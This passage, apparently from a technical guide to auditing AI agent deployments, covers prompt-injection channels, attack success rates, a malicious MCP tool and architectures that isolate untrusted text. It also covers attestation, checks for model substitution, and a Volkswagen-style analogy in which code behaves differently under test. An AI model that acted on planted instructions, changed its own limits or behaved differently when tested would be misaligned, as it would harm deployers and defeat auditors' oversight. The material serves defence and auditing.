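| Tool descriptions from MCP servers | Whoever runs or publishes the server | After the agent connects, and after updates | A local server's code, but not a remote server's |
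| Skills | The author, and anyone who can edit the installed copy | When the agent loads the skill | The installed copy |
| Instruction files in code repositories | Anyone who can change the repository | Usually when a session starts | The files in the deployer's own repositories |
| Saved memory | The agent, and indirectly the authors of whatever it reads | In later runs | The notes saved so far |
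| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and the authors of whatever it reads | During the run | The connection, but not the messages |
| Remote files checked on a schedule | The file's owner | Each time the timer fires | The address and the timetable |

A skill is a downloadable folder that contains written instructions and often scripts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found evidence that half could run shell commands and 13% could access credentials. A skill's author can also list "allowed tools". In at least one major agent, this list lets the skill use those tools without asking for permission and leaves every other tool available, so an auditor would be wrong to record it as an enforced limit.

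File review works fairly well for skills, because installing a skill copies its folder, so the auditor can read the same text as the model. It works less well if the skill tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a website. Most skills are probably not malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour. That count is probably too low, since the researchers ran only the skills an earlier scan had flagged.

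Coding agents read instruction files such as CLAUDE.md from the repository they are working in. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that these files can give an attacker a durable way to shape an agent's behaviour. The purchasing agent doesn't read a repository, but the manufacturer's engineers might use a coding agent to maintain the order tool. A line planted in one of the coding agent's instruction files could then lead it to change the $2,000 check.

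Saved memory can carry an outside influence into later runs. For example, an agent reads a supplier's catalogue and saves the note "keep a year's stock of bearings", and the next run loads the note with no sign that it came from a supplier. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a command shell for agents. The shell stores a trust label with each file, and any later session that reads the file inherits the label. An auditor can ask whether the deployer's memory system labels saved notes in a similar way.

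Messages between agents can also hide where an instruction came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which an instruction planted in a database passes from one agent to another. If the manufacturer had a separate research agent, the supplier's advice could reach the purchasing agent as the research agent's recommendation.

The manufacturer might have the agent fetch a remote file every morning, such as a trade association's buying guidance. The association could change the guidance at any time, and a version number may not reveal the change. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same requests to tools on 16 MCP servers. From 22 days onward, seven tools gave different answers, although every recorded server version was unchanged. Some of these differences are harmless, since one of the tools reports current conditions.

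### How often agents follow planted instructions

Nguyen and colleagues gave agents 40 tasks, such as debugging and organising files, in isolated test environments. They planted 56 kinds of attack in places such as file contents, file names and terminal output. The attackers' goals included leaking credentials and corrupting data. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defences, the attacks' average success rate was 19.6%.

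Individual models followed planted instructions in 8.4% to 41.9% of runs, excluding Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose 3.2% rate came from runs that a cost cap cut short. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.4's rate was 12.6%, lower than GPT-5's 26.3% but higher than the 8.4% of the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

The scaffold code also affects whether an attack works. When the team replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 worked again. Chance may explain part of that drop, because an attack that works once can fail on a second try with the same software. Still, an auditor shouldn't apply a published attack success rate to a deployment that runs different code.

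People had much lower success per attempt in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also showed no sign of it, which made success harder. But participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack.

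A low rate per attempt is limited comfort if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 139 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹³⁹ ≈ 50%

Both studies used instructions that the user clearly wouldn't want the agent to follow. Advice to build a year's stock looks like normal purchasing information, so a model may be less likely to reject it. The auditor can measure this by putting a page with that advice in a test copy and running the agent 20 times. If the agent never over-orders, the formula for clean samples gives a 95% upper limit of about 14% on the over-ordering rate for that page and model. The newest models in both studies already have successors, so a fresh test is more informative than either published rate.

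Deployers can also add a warning to the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues found that explicit instructions to resist planted commands cut the average success rate of a subset of especially successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. The warning is easy to add and greatly reduced these attacks' success, but it is still a written limit, and some attacks got past it.

### Tools that change after approval

In September 2025 an impostor published an email tool called postmark-mcp, using the name of the email company Postmark. Postmark said the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the tool may have been harmless for only two days.

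An auditor could have correctly approved version 1.0.15, but a deployment that automatically installed the latest version would then have picked up the malicious one. That version added a single line of code, which could work without changing the tool's description or influencing the model.

Ordinary changes are far more common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may be trivial, because any rewritten description counts. But 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, though neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a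 takeover.

The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so an auditor who wants to compare them later has to save a copy. Kraishan's scanner found no overt hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of the 14,353 servers whose code it could fetch. It could have missed disguised ones, but for now a changed tool seems a more likely problem than a description that was malicious from the start.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, surveyed eight MCP client products and found none that asks for new approval when a tool starts accepting more kinds of input, although they couldn't determine the behaviour of two. Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands on a computer, made such a change when it added an argument that lets the agent choose which shell interprets the command. All the old calls still worked, so the update would have passed a compatibility check, but a safety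 rule written for one shell's commands may not work in another.

The obvious remedy is to have a person approve every change, which takes some work. Across 604 releases of 39 servers, Ameur and colleagues counted 2,004 changes to existing tools' definitions, or about 51 per server over 21 months. Their method requires approval only when a tool's new inputs might allow something the old ones didn't, which leaves 645 changes to approve. However, it ignores changes to tools' descriptions, which someone auditing an agent for bounded goals should also want to see because the model reads them.

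Comparing tool definitions can't catch a change in the code behind them. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of DBHub, a database tool. Version 0.22.2 accepted a call that changed a database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. If a deployer went back to the older version to fix an unrelated fault, read-only mode would no longer block that call, even though the deployer hadn't edited any permissions.

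### What an auditor can still check

The auditor can extend the list of insertion points in the deployer's templates to cover every outside channel. For each channel, the list should record who can write to it, whether its content can change without the deployer's approval, and what the agent can do after reading it. For example, a catalogue page matters much more if the agent can place orders than if it only writes summaries.

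The deployer can freeze some of the channels by fixing the version of each package and recording a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. This works for skills, instruction files, local MCP servers and saved copies of tool descriptions. The software should not load anything whose hash doesn't match. For a remote MCP server, the deployer can hash the tool descriptions but not the code, which stays on the supplier's machine. Hashing a catalogue page would be pointless because the agent needs current prices.

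A separate check should cover who can change the agent's configuration and instruction files, especially whether the agent itself can. NVIDIA recommends blocking all writes to these files by the agent, without letting users approve exceptions. It also recommends that the operating system enforce the block, because an application can inspect a command before it starts but can't control which other programs the command launches.

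The auditor should also trace each permission and budget to where the software reads it, and check whether retrieved text could lead the agent to change it. For example, if the key for the stock tool permits writing, the agent could respond to the catalogue page by raising the bearing's reorder level from 40 to 10,400. On every later run, the agent would then find a shortage of bearings, even if it did not open the page again. Making the key read-only would prevent the agent from changing the level through that tool.

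### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Some designs stop the model that chooses actions from reading untrusted text at all. The best known is CaMeL, in which, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model writes a plan as a short program based only on the trusted request. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't issue instructions to the first. Costa and colleagues built a related system called FIDES, which plans one step at a time. In the purchasing agent, it could work like this:

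1. The planning model reads the system prompt and the stock counts, which the deployer has labelled as trusted, and asks for a catalogue search.
2. The software labels the search result untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planning model sees the variable's name but not the page.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the price. The software stores the answer in another untrusted variable.
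4. The planning model requests an order for 80 bearings, with the price variable filled in.
5. Before running the order tool, the software checks the labels against a policy. The decision to order and the quantity must come from trusted data, but the price may come from the catalogue.

Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The supplier's advice therefore can't influence the decision to order unless the planning model opens the variable, in which case the software blocks the order or asks a person. The advice may still affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can't buy anything.

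FIDES guarantees that no important action goes ahead if untrusted text directly influenced the decision to take it. This holds whatever the text contains, as long as the labels and policies are correct. The guarantee also depends on system messages and tool descriptions being trustworthy, so FIDES offers no protection if an MCP server changes a description after approval.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. An ordinary agent on GPT-4o allowed 152 successful attacks, while FIDES with its policies switched on allowed none. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

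| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Performance drops on the banking tasks because many of them ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A stronger reasoning model did better, reaching 68% on the travel tasks. The comparison is also a little unfair to FIDES, because many real agents ask a person before taking important actions, and the ordinary agent in the test didn't have to.

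Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reduce such requests by letting the user endorse a piece of text. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a buyer who endorsed the catalogue page to get its delivery terms would also be endorsing the advice about a year's stock.

Later work found that false data is harder to stop than false instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks using planted data succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies. For the purchasing agent, a catalogue could falsely list a minimum order of 10,400 bearings. If the policy lets the quantity come from the catalogue, the agent could buy a year's stock even though the catalogue contains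 no instructions. Requiring the quantity to come from a trusted source would prevent this, but the agent would then need help with genuine minimum orders.

An auditor should also check that the policies are switched on. *The LLMbda Calculus*, which reran CaMeL independently, found that CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on but became much less useful. With the policies off, when the task was to follow a file's instructions, the planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, which defeated the separation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tasks that require acting on untrusted content as the deepest open problem for these designs.

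The loss in completed tasks may be shrinking. Kim and colleagues' shell applies the same kind of labels to files and network connections. Without human approvals, it stopped every attack in their tests, even when they assumed the attacker fully controlled the model's output. In a separate comparison that allowed approvals, it completed 7.9 to 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks than a permissive sandbox but needed far fewer approvals per completed task.

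### Limits after the aim has changed

If the purchasing agent adopts the supplier's aim, it will try to buy 10,400 bearings at $6 each, for a total of $62,400. The order tool's $2,000 check allows at most 333 bearings per order, so the agent needs 32 orders. At one order per turn, it can place them within a single 40-turn run.

| Limit | Kind | What happens to the $62,400 purchase |
|---|---|---|
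| Stop when parts are above their reorder levels | Written | It goes ahead if the model puts the supplier's advice first |
| Never spend over $10,000 a day | Written | It may finish in one run, if the model also sets this aside |
| A ledger that rejects orders above $10,000 a day | Enforced | It takes seven days |
| A maximum stock of 400 bearings, checked by the order tool | Enforced | The tool rejects orders beyond 400 bearings |

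The page can lead the model to ignore the written limits, but it doesn't affect the ledger. The ledger only slows the purchase, though. The manufacturer has a week to notice the growing pile of bearings, and if nobody looks, the agent still gets its year's stock.

The maximum stock level restricts the new aim more directly, because it limits the quantity the page told the agent to increase. The tool has to count bearings already on order, and the agent must not be able to edit the maximum or the stock count. The limit will occasionally block a sensible purchase, such as a large final order for a part going out of production, and a manager would then have to raise it. Like the ledger, it doesn't cover orders placed by email.

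## Checking that the reviewed files are the ones in use

Suppose the manufacturer adds the ledger and the maximum stock level to its order tool, shows the auditor the new code, and keeps running last month's version. The auditor's findings would be correct for the files but would not apply to the agent that places the orders. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the files are genuine (true copies of what is running) and complete (including everything that affects the agent).

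### Genuine files and complete files

A deployer can supply genuine files that are incomplete. The manufacturer could hand over true copies of the purchasing agent's prompt, tools and loop without mentioning a second agent that has its own marketplace key and a prompt to minimise parts cost. Or it could supply everything for the first agent except the table of customer settings, where one factory's buying priority is still "secure supply at any cost". An engineer might omit that table innocently, thinking of it as data and not as part of the agent.

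The auditor can check whether files are genuine one at a time. It is harder to check that none are missing, because a missing file leaves no trace in the others. The best approach is to start from records that somebody else keeps and work back to the files. The marketplace's statement lists every order on the account, and each should match a logged run of an agent the auditor has reviewed. If the statement lists 1,240 orders in March and only 1,105 match logged runs, the manufacturer has to explain the other 135. A person may have placed them, the logs may be incomplete, or another agent may be in use. The auditor can similarly check the number of model calls against the model provider's bill. Neither record covers everything, since orders by email appear only in suppliers' invoices and a second agent could use a different model provider.

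To find settings stored in places the review has missed, the auditor can search the code for every place where it reads from a database, a web address or the server's own settings, and ask to see what is there.

Matching orders to runs requires good logs, which many deployers seem to lack. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The security company Illumio published the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells microsegmentation, which restricts the connections between a company's systems, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

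The 49% is also the respondents' own estimate, and it may be too high, given how many claimed visibility until the survey asked a narrower question. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report from another security vendor, Palo Alto Networks, with a similar finding. An auditor should probably test the logs before planning work that depends on them.

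### Evidence from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | What it establishes | Whom or what the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's statement | The deployer vouches for the files | The honesty and knowledge of whoever signs |
| Screenshots | How a screen looked at one moment | Whoever chose and captured the image |
| A walkthrough | The settings of the system on display | The staff who chose which system to display |
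| Read access to the live repository and settings | The current files and their history | The deployer's process for installing those files |
| Matching hashes | The reviewed and deployed builds are identical | The program that reports the deployed hash |
| A reproducible build | The reviewed source code produces that build | The compiler and any outside packages |
| Remote attestation | Which software a machine loaded at the start | The chip's maker and the chip's security |

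If a signed statement is false, customers can hold the signer responsible, but the signer may be honestly mistaken. For example, an xAI manager could have vouched for Grok's prompt on the morning of 14 May 2025 without knowing that an employee had secretly changed it a few hours earlier.

A walkthrough is better than screenshots because the auditor can choose what to open. The auditor might ask for the log of a run that started ten minutes ago and compare its rendered prompt with the reviewed template. Read access to the repository lets the auditor return unannounced and look at old versions, although somebody with enough rights can rewrite the history. It also doesn't show the auditor what the server is running, which may be an older version or one that an engineer edited directly.

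The auditor can check that the reviewed build (the packaged program that the deployer installs) is the one in use by comparing its hash with the hash of the deployed build. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes an automatic check that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt hash with the approved versions before the agent runs, and blocks it if anything differs. The design has been tested only in simulation, and the check runs only once, when a request first arrives. It also runs in the same process as the rest of the system, so anyone who controlled that process could make it report the approved hash.

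Matching hashes show that two builds are the same, but not that they came from the source code the auditor read. Building the same source twice often gives different files, because the build tools insert the date or fetch a newer version of a package. If the deployer keeps such details constant, the build becomes reproducible, and the auditor can build the program from the reviewed source on a separate computer and should get the same hash as the deployed build.

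Remote attestation removes the need to trust the deployer's own program to report the hash. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which would work like this for the purchasing agent:

1. The auditor sends the machine a fresh random number.
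2. The processor takes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and configuration that the protected environment loaded at the start.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number, using a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature, checks that the random number is the one sent (so the report isn't an old copy), and compares the measurement with the hash of the reviewed build.

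If everything matches, the auditor has strong evidence that the machine started with the reviewed software. But as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out, attestation proves the identity of code, not that it is benign. A program that keeps searching for lower costs can pass as easily as one that stops once 60 parts are in stock.

The manufacturer could also show the auditor one attested machine and place its real orders from another. To prevent this, a service could hold the marketplace key and release it only to a program with the approved measurement. This would also help with completeness, because a hidden second agent would need its own key, and the marketplace could confirm that the manufacturer has no other.

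### Text that the program fetches later

The processor measures the software when it loads. If the purchasing agent's code contains the address of a settings table, the measurement covers the address but not the table's contents. A factory manager could change the buying priority in that table an hour later, and the next attestation would give the same result. Attestation would also miss changes to catalogue pages, saved memories and tool descriptions from remote servers.

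*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that uses this gap deliberately. The system measures a public wrapper program containing a guardrail (software that checks an agent's behaviour), then loads the developer's private agent into it. A user can verify that the guardrail was present without seeing the agent. This reveals nothing about the instructions in the agent's prompt, so an auditor of bounded goals would need to read the prompt separately.

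The deployer can close part of the gap by having the measured program check each text as it arrives. The program could hash the settings table and start a run only if the hash is on an approved list inside the build. Since the list is part of the measurement, the attestation would cover the settings too. This works for settings that change every few months, but not for catalogue pages.

Another option is to attest an agent's actions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system designed for AI agents on shared supercomputers. It attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. A similar system monitoring the purchasing agent could flag an order for 10,400 bearings, whatever text had prompted it, but only if someone had written a constraint that the order breaks.

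### Checking the calls to the model

The deployer's files name a model, but another company runs it, and the calls may pass through a reseller. Models differ a lot in how well they follow written limits, and a provider could save money by serving a cheaper model or a compressed version of the named one. It could also add its own text to the prompt.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that the provider attach a signed record to every reply. The record contains a hash of the request and a hash of the reply, so anyone who holds both can recompute the hashes and check the signature. If a reseller legitimately rewrites a request, it signs a receipt for the change. This mainly helps an auditor detect whether the deployer altered a logged prompt afterwards, because the prompt would no longer match its hash. But the deployer could still leave whole calls out of the log, so the auditor should compare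 the number of records with the provider's bill. AEX also doesn't prove which model ran or that the provider added no hidden prompt, and a dishonest signer can sign a false record. AEX is a prototype, and providers would need to adopt it.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the computation itself. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves a compact record of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer (the numbers from which it computes the next token). A verifier with a copy of the model feeds in the prompt and reply, recomputes those values and counts the mismatches. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the method tolerates up to 38 mismatches.

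When Ong and colleagues reran the same model and prompt on varied hardware and software, at most 28 values mismatched. When they secretly added an instruction, such as one to always praise tacos, at least 67 mismatched. In their experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, and each record took only 258 bytes. They warn that minor prompt changes are harder to detect, so a single altered digit in a long system prompt might go undetected. A provider could also cheat by writing the reply with a cheap model and using the expensive one only to produce the records. The verifier also needs the model's weights, which the makers of most leading models don't release.

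Model equality testing needs no help from the provider. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy, then compare the two sets of replies. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. In simplified form:

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

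If both sets come from the same model, a reply should resemble replies in the other set about as much as those in its own, and the distance will be near zero. Suppose two replies from the same set match at 12 positions on average, but two from different sets match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

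With an average of ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of the models. It did better on complete swaps, missing only some between members of the Llama family. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per test, 11 differed from Meta's published weights.

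A test can report a different model when only the prompt has changed. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept five models unchanged and varied only the system message, and model equality testing wrongly reported a substitution in 10 of 15 cases. Even a single space was enough to mislead it for three of the models. Their own method is based on which tool a model picks when several would work equally well, which depends much less on the prompt. It raised one false alarm in the same 15 cases and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. However, it can miss partial substitution. It detected nothing wrong when a simulated provider served GPT-4o half the time and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini otherwise. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that replacing only a small share of replies is hard to detect and still saves the provider money.

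| Method | Needs the provider's cooperation? | Checks the model? | Checks the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | Yes | No | The text the deployer sent, but not text the provider added |
| TOPLOC | Yes | Yes | Yes, though small changes may escape |
| Model equality testing | No | Yes | No |
| AgentProv | No | Yes | No |

The two methods that work without cooperation require a trusted reference. If a model's weights are unpublished, an auditor can check a reseller against the maker's official service, but has nothing independent to check the maker against. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, assessed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers acting alone can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider, including remote attestation of the machines that run the model.

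Auditors can do a simple check for hidden prompts by counting the tokens in the text the deployer sent and comparing the total with the provider's count, which is usually reported for each request. If the provider's count is consistently 25 higher, something has probably added text. Wang and colleagues compared counts for 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and found that 44% deviated from the model's official format. Not all of those services had hidden prompts, and a provider could conceal one by reporting a false count.

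### How code analysis exposed Volkswagen's emissions software

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed laboratory emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road. The laboratories measured correctly, but the cars behaved differently during tests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They published the results in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, while US regulators were withholding approval for its 2016 models.

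The road tests had shown that something was wrong, but not how the cars cheated. Moritz Contag and colleagues explained this in *How They Did It* (2017) after analysing firmware, the software inside the engine's control unit. The program tracked how far the car had travelled since starting and compared this with stored curves that matched the official test cycles. If the drive fitted a curve, the car kept its emissions low. The researchers then wrote a tool to search for the same logic and found a potential cheating function in more than 400 of about 900 firmware images, spanning eight years.

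They did this without the source code or the company's cooperation. They got firmware from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums, along with technical documents that described the control unit's functions. The documents described the relevant function as a way to manage engine noise, so a reader who trusted the label could have missed it. Bosch supplied the control unit and its software, but whether the function recognised a test depended on the curves stored in the settings as well as on the code.

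An agent's scaffold code could contain a similar branch. It might detect that it is running in a test copy and load a more cautious prompt, perhaps innocently, because engineers don't want tests to place real orders. The auditor should search for any code that depends on the name of the environment, the account or the date, and read every branch. Agents are harder to check than cars in one respect, because every Volkswagen owner had a copy of the firmware, while the purchasing agent runs on the manufacturer's servers and outsiders can examine only what the manufacturer lets them see.

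### Reviewing confidential files

Deployers have good reasons to keep these files private. A system prompt may reveal how the manufacturer negotiates, and captured prompts may contain its customers' prices. The usual compromise is on-site review, in which the auditor reads the files at the deployer's office, on a computer with no internet connection, and leaves with notes but no copies. US courts often order a similar arrangement when one company must show another its source code in a patent dispute.

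The auditor should insist that the computer have the complete files and tools for searching and building them, since an auditor who can only scroll through code will miss a lot. The auditor should also insist on choosing which files to open and on calculating the hashes with a program that the deployer didn't write. An auditor who takes the hashes away can confirm months later that a deployed build is the reviewed one, without keeping the build itself.

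However, a hash can reveal a short secret. If a file contains only a daily spending limit, an outsider could hash every plausible amount until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this, but the deployer needs to keep the string for later checks.

Customers can benefit from the review without seeing the files. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that checking an attestation requires only the hash of the code. If the auditor publishes the hash of the reviewed build, a neighbouring factory can request an attestation from the manufacturer's machine and check whether the hashes match. The survey also suggests letting a language model read the private code inside a protected environment and release only its assessment. No human reviewer would then see the code, but language models missed many of the endless loops in the comparison by Hou and colleagues.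 For now, a factory would do better to rely on a human review of the files and an attestation that the reviewed build is running.
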